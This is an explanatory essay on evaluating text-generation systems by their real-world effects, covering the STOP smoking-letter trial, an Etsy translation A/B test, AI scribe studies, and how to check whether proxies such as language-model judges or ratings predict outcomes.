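The personalised letters did no better than the fixed one. Despite random assignment, the STOP group had the most heavy smokers and the fixed-letter group the fewest. After adjusting for this and other differences, Lennox and colleagues estimated that people who got the fixed letter were 66% more likely to quit than people who got only the note. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4% less likely to 186% more likely. They conclude that the fixed letter was effective, which is a little stronger than that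 interval justifies. They also estimate that it cost no more than £89 per additional person who quit, so a general practice might still sensibly send it.

The trial was too small for the differences it found. The researchers had calculated that they needed 590 people in each group to detect a rise in quitting from 8% to 13%, but far fewer people quit than they had expected. By the formula used earlier for the hospital's experiment, the number per group needed to detect the difference between the STOP letter and the thank-you note is:

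n = 7.84 × (0.0350 × 0.9650 + 0.0259 × 0.9741) ÷ (0.0350 − 0.0259)² ≈ 5,600

That is more than six times as many people as each group had. Detecting the difference between the fixed letter and the STOP letter would take about 7,800 people per group. These figures are rough because the differences they are based on are uncertain. Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, put the cost of the trial at about £30 per participant. At that price, three groups of 5,600 would have cost around £500,000.

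In the follow-up questionnaire, 154 people (6.0%) said they had stopped smoking, but the researchers could verify only 89 (3.5%) with saliva tests. Most of the other 65 may have been telling the truth when they answered. Thirty-three had started smoking again before anyone could collect a sample, and another 23 gave no sample or had theirs lost in the laboratory. The tests of the remaining nine apparently did not support their answers.

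Relying on the questionnaire would have overstated the quit rate by 73%. The comparison between groups may still be valid if people exaggerate equally in every group, but people who have just received an encouraging letter may be keener to report success. Participants' memories were also unreliable. About a fifth of the people who were sent only the thank-you note and answered the follow-up said they remembered receiving a letter about quitting.

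A trial like this can show that a system failed without showing why. Reiter and colleagues suggest that personalising such letters may be pointless, that a four-page questionnaire may reveal too little about a smoker's life, or that STOP's rules may have been poor. The letters may also have helped some groups, such as heavy smokers, but too few people in those groups quit for the trial to detect an effect. One clue suggests that the rules were at fault. Every fixed letter contained practical tips on how to stop, but only about a third of the STOP letters did, because the psychological theory behind the system reserved such tips for certain smokers. Participants' most common complaint about the content of the STOP letters was that they wanted more practical advice.

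If the hospital randomised its doctors, those with the tool might pass on its best phrases to colleagues without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Randomising whole wards would reduce this problem, but a hospital has few wards, and one unusually busy ward could distort the result.

### An A/B test with online shoppers

An A/B test applies the same logic to a website or app, where software can assign people to versions automatically and log what they do. This makes it much cheaper than a clinical trial, which probably explains why 37 of the 45 impact evaluations Reiter found were A/B tests.

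*Measuring the behavioral impact of machine translation quality improvements with A/B testing* (Russell and Gillespie, 2016) evaluated translations on Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. The site used a general-purpose translation program that translated "clutch" as the car part, although Etsy's sellers almost always mean a handbag. Russell and Gillespie trained three customised systems to translate from English into French. All three scored much higher than the general program on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. Bilingual raters clearly preferred only one of them to the general program, the one with the smallest gain in BLEU, and Russell and Gillespie chose it for the A/B test.

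For 66 days, the site randomly assigned 88,106 visitors who asked for French translations to either the general program or the customised one. With the customised program, visitors viewed 3.37% more pages per visit, the share of visits in which they added something to their basket rose by 2.92%, and the share in which they bought something rose by 8.72%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in purchases was 2.61% to 14.82%, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 8.72%.

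The 8.72% is a relative increase. If 2% of visits had ended in a purchase before, about 2.17% would afterwards. Russell and Gillespie withheld the actual rates for data privacy reasons, so readers can't work out how many extra sales the new system produced or whether they covered its cost.

Two details of the method also affect how much to trust the interval. The site identified visitors by their browser, so someone who browsed on a phone and bought on a laptop may have seen both translations, which would make the difference look smaller. The results also count visits rather than visitors, and visits by the same person are not independent. Russell and Gillespie do not say whether they allowed for this, and if they did not, the true interval is wider.

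The test is still good evidence that better translations caused more purchases, because people were shown translations at random. It doesn't show that the shoppers were better off. A translation that made goods sound more attractive than they were would also increase sales, at least until customers began returning their purchases.

The hospital could use an A/B test to choose between two versions of its tool. The design is less suited to comparing the tool with no tool. If letters were randomly assigned to be written with or without a draft, habits a doctor picked up from the drafts could carry over to the letters written without one.

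### Consultation notes before and after

Moramarco's 2024 before-and-after study found that doctors corrected software-written summaries of consultations 9% faster than they had written their own. He calculated how long 20 clinicians spent writing summaries of real consultations, then how long the same clinicians spent editing the software's summaries over seven months. To check that they had not saved time by becoming careless, he also had 20 summaries of each kind examined for mistakes, and the edited ones had slightly fewer. According to Reiter, the time saved depended on the type of consultation.

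Studies like this can use data that an organisation already collects, and nobody has to go without the tool. However, the measured effect includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. For example, the staff may have gained experience, or the record system may have become faster.

Results for AI scribes, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the doctor to check, show how misleading this can be. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of early studies, describes one with 3,442 users. Their average time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient, which looks like a saving of 9%. But over the same period, doctors in the same setting who did not use the tool went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Subtracting their change gives a better estimate of the effect:

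effect = (4.8 − 5.3) − (4.7 − 5.0) = −0.2 minutes

The saving shrinks from 30 seconds to about 12, or 4%. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that without the tool the users' times would have fallen by as much as the non-users' did. The result is also rough, because each average is rounded to a tenth of a minute, which matters when the difference is so small.

Moramarco had no comparison group, so some of his 9% could have a similar explanation. The figure could also be too low if the clinicians were still learning to edit efficiently in the first months. The choice of participants can also bias the result. If the hospital gave its tool to the doctors who had been slowest last month, some would speed up anyway because they had been slow only through bad luck, such as having several complicated patients.

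Moramarco's earlier tests used mock consultations. *A Preliminary Study on Evaluating Consultation Notes With Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2021) found that editing a generated note was faster than writing one. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger test, with five family doctors and 57 mock consultations. For each one, the doctors edited four generated notes and one written by the clinician who had conducted the consultation. They did not know that one of the notes was human-written.

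| Average per note | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Editing time (seconds) | 96.5 | 136.4 |
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |

The generated notes clearly needed more work, but the 2022 test did not compare editing them with writing from scratch, so it could not show whether the software would save time. It suggests a limit on the savings, since doctors spent over a minute and a half reading and changing even a colleague's note. Some of those changes were matters of taste, because some doctors record everything and others only the most important facts.

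The 136 seconds might not apply in a clinic either. The evaluators edited five notes on the same consultation, with their own notes on the screen. In the 2024 study, doctors edited one summary during or just after a conversation with their own patient. They already knew what had happened, but they may also have had another patient waiting.

In *Examples of evaluating real-world impact*, Reiter compares Moramarco's result with a before-and-after study by Duggan and colleagues (2025), in which a newer tool reduced writing time by 20%. He suggests that the gain was larger because the technology was better, as Moramarco's software used BART, an older language model. That is plausible, but the studies also involved different clinicians and workplaces, and neither design can separate the effect of the software from the effects of its surroundings.

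### Observational studies

Sometimes an organisation has nothing to compare a system with, because nobody did the job before. Reiter's example is a system that alerts credit officers to news about companies that have borrowed money. Its developers, Nygaard and colleagues (2024), reported that 23% of 3,500 manually sorted alerts contained information that was new to the officers.

This result shows that some of the alerts were informative in normal use, but not that the officers made better lending decisions or that the useful alerts were worth the time they spent dismissing the rest. The evaluation covered three years, whereas Reiter notes that most last only weeks or months. A longer evaluation can reveal whether a system becomes less useful as its novelty wears off or the world changes.

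Other observational studies compare people who use a system with people who do not, but the two groups may have differed from the start. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compares emergency visits with and without an AI scribe, and the physicians chose when to use it. If they used it mainly for simple cases, their notes would have been quicker to write anyway. The comparison would instead make a helpful tool look useless if they saved it for long, complicated conversations.

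Evaluators can adjust for recorded differences, such as the severity of a patient's condition, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how comfortable a doctor is with new software.

A finding that heavier users benefit more is weak evidence that a tool works, because people choose how much to use it. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports a study at several institutions in which clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved the most time. Using the scribe more may save more time, but it is just as possible that the clinicians whose work it suits best, and who would save time at any level of use, choose to use it most.

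### Randomised trials of AI scribes

Randomised trials avoid this problem, and researchers have now run at least two on AI scribes. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The researchers used computer logs to measure the time spent writing notes, and questionnaires to measure workload and exhaustion. The table gives the differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

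| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Reported task load (0–400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Reported work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Share of visits with the tool | 33.5% | 29.5% |

Nabla saved a measurable amount of time, while DAX Copilot may have saved none. Yet the physicians with DAX Copilot reported at least as much relief as those with Nabla. The intervals overlap too much for the trial to show that either product is better on time or workload.

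Doctors can feel less burdened without saving time. A doctor who no longer has to type while a patient is talking may find the day less tiring, even if checking the draft afterwards takes just as long. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement could come from being pleased to have a new tool, or from disappointment in the control group. Such feelings are less likely to affect logged times. In the 2021 mock consultations, by contrast, editing seemed to demand more concentration than writing, although only three clinicians took part.

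Physicians used the scribes in about a third of their visits, which helps explain the modest savings. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, the average saving in those visits would be roughly 9.5 ÷ 0.295, or 32%. The hospital shouldn't expect to save 32% by making such a tool compulsory, because the physicians probably used it where they expected it to help most. The 9.5% figure is the relevant one for an organisation deciding whether to offer an optional tool.

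The other trial took place at the University of Wisconsin. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, it randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three groups that started using the tool in successive six-week waves. In this stepped-wedge design, everyone eventually gets the tool, which makes recruitment easier, and those still waiting act as the control group. Because more people have the tool in later weeks, the analysis has to separate the tool's effect from the effect of the season.

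Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Clinicians also reported less work exhaustion, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, state that the software's maker did not fund the trial, which removes one common reason to doubt the results.

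Studies without randomisation have produced more striking figures for burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study at several centres, found that the share of participants reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. It also reports this as 74% lower odds of burnout, which readers could easily mistake for a 74% drop in the number of burnt-out clinicians, although the share fell by only about a quarter. Because the study had no control group, it cannot show how much of that drop was due to the scribe.

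*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviews 13 studies of AI scribes and rates the evidence that the scribes save time as low-certainty. Its prediction intervals for burnout, which estimate the range where the effect at a new site would probably fall, include the possibility of no effect. The review describes the reductions in task load at UCLA as significant for both products, although the trial's own interval for Nabla just includes zero.

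Simulations have overestimated how much time scribes save in clinics. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, family doctors spent 36.3% of a simulated consultation on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69.1%, which is seven times the saving with Nabla at UCLA. Doctors in the simulation used the scribe in every consultation that was meant to have one, whereas many doctors in clinics leave it switched off.

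UCLA Health cautions that its trial covered one academic medical centre over a short period, and both products have probably changed since it ended in January 2025. On present evidence, a hospital that buys an AI scribe can reasonably expect it to save doctors minutes a day and leave them somewhat less tired, but the hospital would need its own trial to know whether this holds for its staff.

### Chains of outcomes

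Organisations usually buy a system to achieve something several steps removed from the text it produces, and an effect can shrink at every step. For example, a better draft might reduce the time a doctor spends on notes, which might reduce the doctor's total time at the computer, which might allow the doctor to see more patients.

TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors' Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time* reports several effects measured in the study that Mass General Brigham describes. Clinicians with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a drop of 10%. Their total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes, or 3%. They also saw about half a patient more per week, which is a 1% increase for someone who sees 50.

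Much of this shrinkage comes from dividing by a larger total. If 16 minutes is 10% of documentation time, clinicians had been spending about 160 minutes a day on it. If 13 minutes is 3% of their time in the record, they had been spending about 430 minutes there. Even if they had spent none of the 16 minutes saved on other tasks in the record, their total time there would have fallen by only 16 ÷ 430, or 3.7%. They may have spent the other three minutes on such tasks, although a difference that small could also be chance. The number of extra patients also depends on scheduling, since a doctor who finishes 13 minutes early can see another patient only if the clinic has booked one.

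The same could happen in software development. Suppose an AI tool doubles the amount of code that a company's programmers write, but the company releases only 20% more software and its sales stay the same. People may still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and these steps limit how much they can release. Sales depend on whether anyone wants the extra software. If the company counted only lines of code, it could conclude that its programmers were twice as productive, even though its customers noticed hardly any difference.

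The percentages measure different quantities, however, so it would be wrong to say that four-fifths of the benefit disappeared between coding and release. Programmers may also have used some of the extra code to improve existing software in ways the number of releases does not reflect.

Effects do not always shrink. In Russell and Gillespie's test, purchases rose by a larger percentage than pages viewed or items added to baskets, although the intervals overlap. A small time saving can also matter a great deal if it removes a bottleneck. If a patient cannot go home until the discharge letter is ready, and the last hospital transport leaves at five o'clock, finishing the letter ten minutes earlier could save a night in hospital.

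Measuring an early step is much easier than measuring a late one. Among people who answered the follow-up in the STOP trial, 64% of those who had received a personalised letter remembered it and 29% had kept it, compared with 46% and 19% of those who had received the fixed letter. By the same formula as before, about 116 people per group would be enough to detect the difference in memory, whereas the difference in quitting would take about 7,800. Researchers could have run a small study of how memorable the letters were and concluded that the personalised ones were a success, even though people in the fixed-letter group were at least as likely to quit.

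An evaluator who can measure the final outcome should still record some of the earlier steps, because they help to locate a failure. For the discharge-letter tool, the hospital could log when the doctor opens the record, when the doctor signs the letter and when the family doctor receives it. If doctors sign letters sooner but the letters then wait until the next morning's batch, family doctors will get them no earlier, and the hospital needs to change its mailing schedule rather than its software.

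## Checking whether a cheaper measure predicts performance

A hospital cannot run a trial every time the vendor updates its discharge-letter tool. It could instead rely on a cheaper measure, such as the number of errors in the drafts, if that measure predicted how much time doctors would save. The hospital would need to check this, because Hastie and Belz note that when several systems are compared, different measures often rank different systems first.

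To test a proxy measure, evaluators score the same systems with the proxy and with the outcome it stands in for, then calculate how closely the two sets of scores are related, usually with the correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of .5 leaves 75% unexplained. Negative correlations are as useful for prediction as positive ones. Error counts, for example, should fall as the time saved rises.

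### Systems, texts and users

The hospital could look for a correlation across tools, across letters or across doctors, depending on what it wants to predict.

| Correlation across | Scores to compare | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Each tool's average error count and average writing time | Choosing a tool |
| Texts | The errors in each draft and the time a doctor took to correct it | Deciding which drafts need extra checks |
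| Users | Each doctor's rating of the tool and the time that doctor saved | Finding out whether the tool helps the doctors who like it |

A measure can predict people's judgements of whole systems better than their judgements of single answers. *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of how well systems answer questions about local knowledge, compared a language model's judgements of the answers with people's. The correlation was above .95 across systems in most conditions, but only about .6 to .8 across single answers. It was higher across systems because averaging over many answers cancels out many of the individual mistakes. A hospital could use a measure like this to rank letter-writing tools with some confidence, but it shouldn't use it to decide which letters to send unchecked.

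The correlation between ratings and speed can also change direction. Suppose experienced doctors write quickly but give low ratings, while new doctors write slowly but give high ones. High ratings would then go with slow writing across doctors, even if every doctor worked faster with the tool they rated higher.

The correlation also depends on which systems are compared. If one of them writes gibberish, almost any measure will rank it last, and that alone can produce a high correlation. Such a correlation would be poor evidence that the measure can distinguish between two good systems.

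### Fifteen systems that described pictures

The best-known test of this kind in NLG is an early one, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008), which used 15 systems from a research competition. Each system received data on a target picture of a person or a piece of furniture and on six other pictures, and had to choose attributes that would identify the target. The same simple program then turned every system's attributes into words, such as "the blue fan facing left", so the systems differed only in the attributes they chose.

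Belz and Gatt ran two experiments, each with 30 participants and 2,250 trials. In the first, participants saw the description and the pictures together. In the second, they read the description, called up the pictures and clicked on the one they thought it described. This let the researchers record reading time and identification time separately, as well as errors.

They compared these results with several measures of how closely each system's descriptions resembled human ones. One of these, the Dice coefficient, counts shared attributes:

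Dice = 2 × (attributes in both descriptions) ÷ (attributes in the system's description + attributes in the human one)

If a person wrote "the blue fan facing left" and a system chose only "blue" and "fan", the Dice score would be 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = .8. MASI is a similar measure that penalises a system less if one set of attributes contains the other. BLEU and its variant NIST compare word sequences, and NIST gives more weight to rare sequences. Belz and Gatt also calculated minimality, the share of a system's descriptions that identified the target with as few attributes as possible.

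The table gives some of the correlations across the 15 systems in the second experiment. Asterisks mark correlations significant at the 5% level. If more human-like descriptions helped people, the correlations in the first four rows would be negative.

| | Reading time | Identification time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | .54* | .22 | .03 |
| BLEU | .39 | .04 | −.08 |
| Dice | .12 | −.28 | −.39 |
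| MASI | .23 | −.17 | −.29 |
| Minimality | .18 | .56* | .51 |

The only significant correlation between similarity and performance was in the wrong direction. People took longer to read descriptions from systems with higher NIST scores. Belz and Gatt called the result unambiguous and concluded that a system's ability to produce human-like output may be unrelated to how well people perform with it. They warned against relying on similarity measures without checking them against task performance, and the paper remains a standard argument for extrinsic evaluation.

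### What the fifteen systems can and cannot show

The warning is sound, but the evidence for "no relationship" is weaker than it looks. With 15 systems, a correlation is significant only if it is above about .51 or below about −.51, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible. To calculate it, the evaluator first converts r to a value called z, whose margin of error depends only on the number of systems, n:

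z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

margin = 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

For BLEU and reading time, r is .39, z is .41 and the margin is .57. Converting the ends of the interval back to correlations gives a range from about −.15 to .75. The data are therefore evidence against high BLEU scores going with much faster reading, but they are consistent with anything from slightly faster to much slower reading. For Dice and errors, the interval runs from about −.75 to .15, so systems with more human-like descriptions may have caused far fewer errors.

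The error counts were a poor test in any case. Each system's descriptions appeared in 150 trials of the second experiment, and participants made between 2 and 11 errors per system. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the systems (p > .4). If the systems were equally accurate, no measure could have predicted which was better.

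One of the 15 systems also had a large influence on the correlations. It had the highest NIST and BLEU scores and an average reading time of 1.84 seconds, while no other system's was above 1.48. Without it, the correlation with reading time, recalculated from the published averages, falls from .54 to about .02 for NIST and from .39 to about −.16 for BLEU.

Minimality raises the same problem. Belz and Gatt mark its correlation of .56 with identification time as significant in their table, but in their discussion they describe the correlation between NIST and reading time as the only significant one. In a companion paper, *Attribute Selection for Referring Expression Generation*, they do address the minimality result. They suggest that the shortest descriptions often leave out the target's type, as in "the small one" instead of "the small fan", which could slow people down. The explanation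 is plausible, but only one system aimed for the shortest possible description. Its minimality was 100%, and the next highest was 20%. Without that system, the correlation falls to about .2.

Belz and Gatt tested 27 correlations between the three performance measures and nine intrinsic ones. Two were significant at the 5% level, but one or two probably would have been even if none of the measures were related. The study gives good reason not to assume that human-like text helps people, though it could not establish that human-likeness and helpfulness are unrelated.

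### How unreliable measures hide a relationship

A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than chance. If the hospital measured the same tools again with other doctors and other letters, reliable scores would come out in much the same order. Unreliable measures make a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of outcome)

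Suppose the clarity of a tool's letters has a true correlation of .6 with the time doctors save. If the clarity ratings have a reliability of .6 and the measured time savings have a reliability of .5, the hospital should expect to observe:

.6 × √(.6 × .5) ≈ .33

A study needs about 20 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .6, and about 70 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of .33. Few evaluators can find 70 systems that do the same job, so collecting more ratings and timings for each system is usually more practical.

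The picture experiments show how severe the problem can be. Error rates in the first experiment did not correlate significantly with those in the second. The correlation is about .32 when calculated from the published figures, excluding a system that had a bug in the first experiment. If that is roughly the reliability of the error rates, even a perfect proxy would be expected to correlate at only √.32, or about .57, with the error rates from a single experiment.

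Evaluators can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. The corrected figure helps them find out whether clarity and time savings are related. The uncorrected figure is more relevant to deciding whether to rely on a particular set of clarity ratings, because the hospital will use those ratings, faults included.

### Whether satisfied users perform better

Usability researchers have much more data on the similar question of whether people who are satisfied with an interface also work faster and more accurately with it. Nielsen and Levy (1994) examined 57 studies and found that in about three-quarters of cases, people preferred the interface they performed better with. But Frøkjær and colleagues (2000) found no correlation among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in data from one experiment, and advised evaluators to measure all three.

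Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, requested the original data from 386 studies and obtained usable data from 73. The average correlation was .25 between effectiveness and efficiency, .20 between efficiency and satisfaction, and .16 between effectiveness and satisfaction. A correlation of .16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Still, each of the three correlations was positive in more than 80% of the studies.

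Two years later, Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found much higher correlations in data from 90 usability tests, most of them from companies. Correlations between measures taken for each task, including satisfaction, averaged .44 to .60. The two teams' results for satisfaction compare as follows, with signs adjusted so that a positive figure means more satisfied people did better.

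| Satisfaction and… | Sauro and Lewis, asked after each task | Sauro and Lewis, asked after the whole test | Hornbæk and Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | .47 | .25 | .15 |
| Few errors | .44 | .16 | .20 |
| Completing the task | .51 | .24 | – |

Much of the disagreement between Hornbæk and Law and Sauro and Lewis disappears when participants are asked about satisfaction at the same point in a test. Many of the studies that Hornbæk and Law analysed asked about satisfaction only once or twice per participant, and their figures are close to those Sauro and Lewis found for whole-test satisfaction. Sauro and Lewis suspect that people's answers at the end of a test also reflect past experience with the product, their opinion of the brand, or an unusually good or bad first task.

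The tasks also differed. Sauro and Lewis had mostly routine office tasks, such as filing an expense report, whereas Hornbæk and Law's collection ranged from clicking on targets to writing essays. The correlation with speed also depended on the kind of error. Mistakes along the way, such as a wrong click, correlated at .44 with slower work, because people lose time correcting them, but mistakes in the finished result correlated at only .16. A wrong dose in a signed discharge letter is a mistake in the finished result and doesn't slow the doctor down, so quick writing would be a poor proxy for accurate letters.

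Nielsen and Levy's three-quarters agreement and Hornbæk and Law's correlation of .2 can both be right, although the first looks like a much stronger relationship. If differences in preference and performance follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .2 would make the two agree in only about 56% of comparisons, and 75% agreement would require a correlation of about .7. Nielsen and Levy compared whole interfaces, for which each study averages over many people. Hornbæk and Law worked with individual people and tasks wherever they could, so their figures include much more random variation. Published studies may also contain more clear winners than ordinary evaluations do, which would make preference look like a better guide than it is.

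Most of Sauro and Lewis's tests involved a single product, so their correlations show that people who struggled with a product were less satisfied with it, but not that the better-liked of two products is faster to use. Averaging also made a large difference. Correlations were about .42 when they used every user's result on every task, and .67 when they used task averages.

Hornbæk and Law also compared people's perceptions of their performance with objective measures. Perceived success had an average correlation of .22 with actual success across six studies, and perceived speed had an average correlation of .30 with measured times across five. Hornbæk and Law conclude that perceptions generally do not correlate with objective measures, because neither average differed significantly from zero. Yet both averages are higher than the .16 and .20 they accept as real relationships between satisfaction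 and performance, and the main difference is that so few studies measured perceptions. The variation between studies is a better reason for caution. Correlations for perceived success ranged from −.23 to .80, so an evaluator could not know in advance whether participants in a new study would judge their own success accurately.

Some of the low correlations may come from unreliable questionnaires. Reliability, measured by how consistently people answered related questions, averaged .81 for established questionnaires and .74 for those researchers had written themselves. The lowest figure for a researcher-written questionnaire was .21.

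### Two museum guides

Evaluations of two related NLG systems that described museum exhibits are often cited as examples of ratings and performance not changing together. According to Hastie and colleagues, users of ILEX, which wrote about jewellery, rated two versions differently but performed similarly with both. With its successor, M-PIRO, users understood more from one version and thought they had learned more, but did not find it significantly more interesting or enjoyable.

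The original M-PIRO paper, *Multi-lingual Evaluation of a Natural Language Generation System* (Karasimos and Isard, 2004), shows less of a contrast. In its experiment, 20 English speakers and 20 Greek speakers read about ancient coins and vessels. For one of the two topics, the system wrote plain texts with one fact per sentence. For the other, it wrote structured texts that combined related facts and compared each exhibit with earlier ones, as in "Unlike the previous vessels". Participants scored an average of 12.8 out of 17 on a multiple-choice test after the structured texts and 10.5 after the plain ones. Before they knew their scores, they also rated their own learning higher with the structured texts (3.65 against 3.12 out of 5).

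Participants' other opinions also favored the structured texts. Of the 40 participants, 35% found the structured texts more interesting and 25% the plain ones. For enjoyment, 15% preferred the structured texts and 10% the plain ones, and everyone else had no preference. These differences are too small to be convincing with so few people, but they don't contradict the test scores. On fluency, 30 participants chose the structured texts and only 5 the plain ones, which is very unlikely to be chance. In M-PIRO, then, people's reports mostly agreed with their performance, although enjoyment was a much less sensitive measure than the test.

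Both evaluations compared only two versions, so neither can provide a correlation across systems. Even a proxy unrelated to performance would rank the better version higher half the time.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a language model to rate texts in place of people. Yang and colleagues found that 46% of the papers from 2025 used such judges, but only 16% of that year's papers checked a judge against human evaluation. They also found that judges may match people's opinions of overall quality but do much worse on specific criteria such as fluency.

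The results of these checks vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that correlated judges' scores with experts' and found values from .40 to .94, with a median of .69. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested judges on summaries of computer code and found much weaker agreement. Hardly any of the judges' correlations with human scores reached .30, and some were negative. Older automatic metrics did better, though still below .50. The models in that study are now old, but newer ones won't necessarily agree more closely with humans, because the correlation also depends on whose opinion the judge has to match.

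*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) showed that a judge's agreement with human ratings depends on who the raters are. Two panels rated 1,600 summaries, and the same judge's scores had correlations of .43 to .61 with three experts but only .03 to .07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random, but the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. Making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The correction for unreliability would not have revealed the problem, because both panels' ratings were reliable. A judge therefore has to be checked against the kind of raters it will replace, such as doctors in a hospital.

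A judge can also correlate perfectly with a doctor's scores without ever matching them, for example by scoring every letter exactly one point higher. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore applied two tests to 54 judges. The first required a correlation of at least .80 with human scores, and 36 judges passed. The second used Cohen's kappa to check whether those judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and 27 of the 36 passed.

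In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, a judge's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with each other. However, the judge rated the best models too high and the worst too low. *EuroExec* attributes the high correlation to this exaggeration, but stretching all the scores by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged, so the differences between models must also have grown relative to the random variation in the judge's scores. The hospital could use such a judge to rank tools, but it would overestimate the differences between them.

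A bias towards one system is more dangerous when the purpose is to compare systems. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had a judge grade what people produced with different language models, then had three people grade 54 submissions per task. The judge's average differed from the human average by 0.33 points for the GPT models and 0.15 for the Claude models. The 0.18-point difference between these gaps was not significant (p = .07), but the sample was too small to rule out a bias large enough to affect a close comparison.

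Small numbers of systems also remain a problem. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a correlation of .60 between a judge's scores and human scores across five models and described it as moderate alignment. With five models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −.6 to .97, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether the judge ranks models as humans do.

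All of these comparisons concern whether a judge can replace human graders. As *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) observes, researchers typically assess judges by how well they match human judgements. Human ratings are often proxies themselves, and correlations do not carry over from one link of a chain to the next. If a judge has a correlation of *a* with ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of *b* with an outcome, the judge's correlation with the outcome can lie anywhere in this range:

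*ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

If a judge's scores correlate with doctors' ratings at .69, the median in the healthcare review, and those ratings correlate with time saved at a fairly generous .5, the correlation between the judge's scores and time saved could be anywhere from −.28 to .97. The hospital's judge could therefore match its doctors' ratings quite well and still tend to give higher scores to tools that save less time. The hospital can only find out by comparing the judge's scores with time saved. Simulated users need the same check, since they poorly predicted where Bean and colleagues' real participants went wrong.

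The case for using a language model as a judge is stronger when the outcome is itself a quality of the text. If the hospital's experts have listed what each letter must contain, a language model could check the finished letters against the list. Its score would then measure performance, and the experts could verify a sample of its decisions directly.

### What would validate a proxy

Medical researchers have long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure that a trial uses in place of an outcome such as death. In one well-known failure, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on them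 than on a placebo.

Irregular beats did correlate with death, but that did not mean a drug that reduced irregular beats would also reduce deaths, because the drugs had other effects on the heart. The same problem could arise with a tool that drafts discharge letters. Suppose drafts with more errors take longer to correct, and the vendor then releases a version that leaves out uncertain statements. Its drafts contain fewer errors, but each letter takes longer than before because doctors have to look up the missing facts and type them in.

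For this reason, medical statisticians ask for more than a correlation across patients. They collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, and test whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. In NLG, evaluators would instead collect many comparisons between systems and calculate the difference in the proxy and the difference in the outcome for each, preferably from a randomised experiment.

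Suppose several hospitals pool the results of 20 comparisons between letter-writing tools. On average, each reduction of one error per draft goes with 20 seconds less work per letter, and 95% of predictions based on this relationship are within 30 seconds of the measured difference. A new version with one fewer error per draft would be predicted to save 20 seconds per letter, but the true result could be anything from 10 seconds lost to 50 seconds saved. The hospitals could be fairly confident of saving time only if the new version had at least 1.5 fewer errors per draft, because the predicted saving would then be at least as large as the 30-second margin of error (1.5 × 20 = 30). Medical statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. It is more useful to a buyer than a correlation because it gives the size of improvement that would justify skipping a trial.

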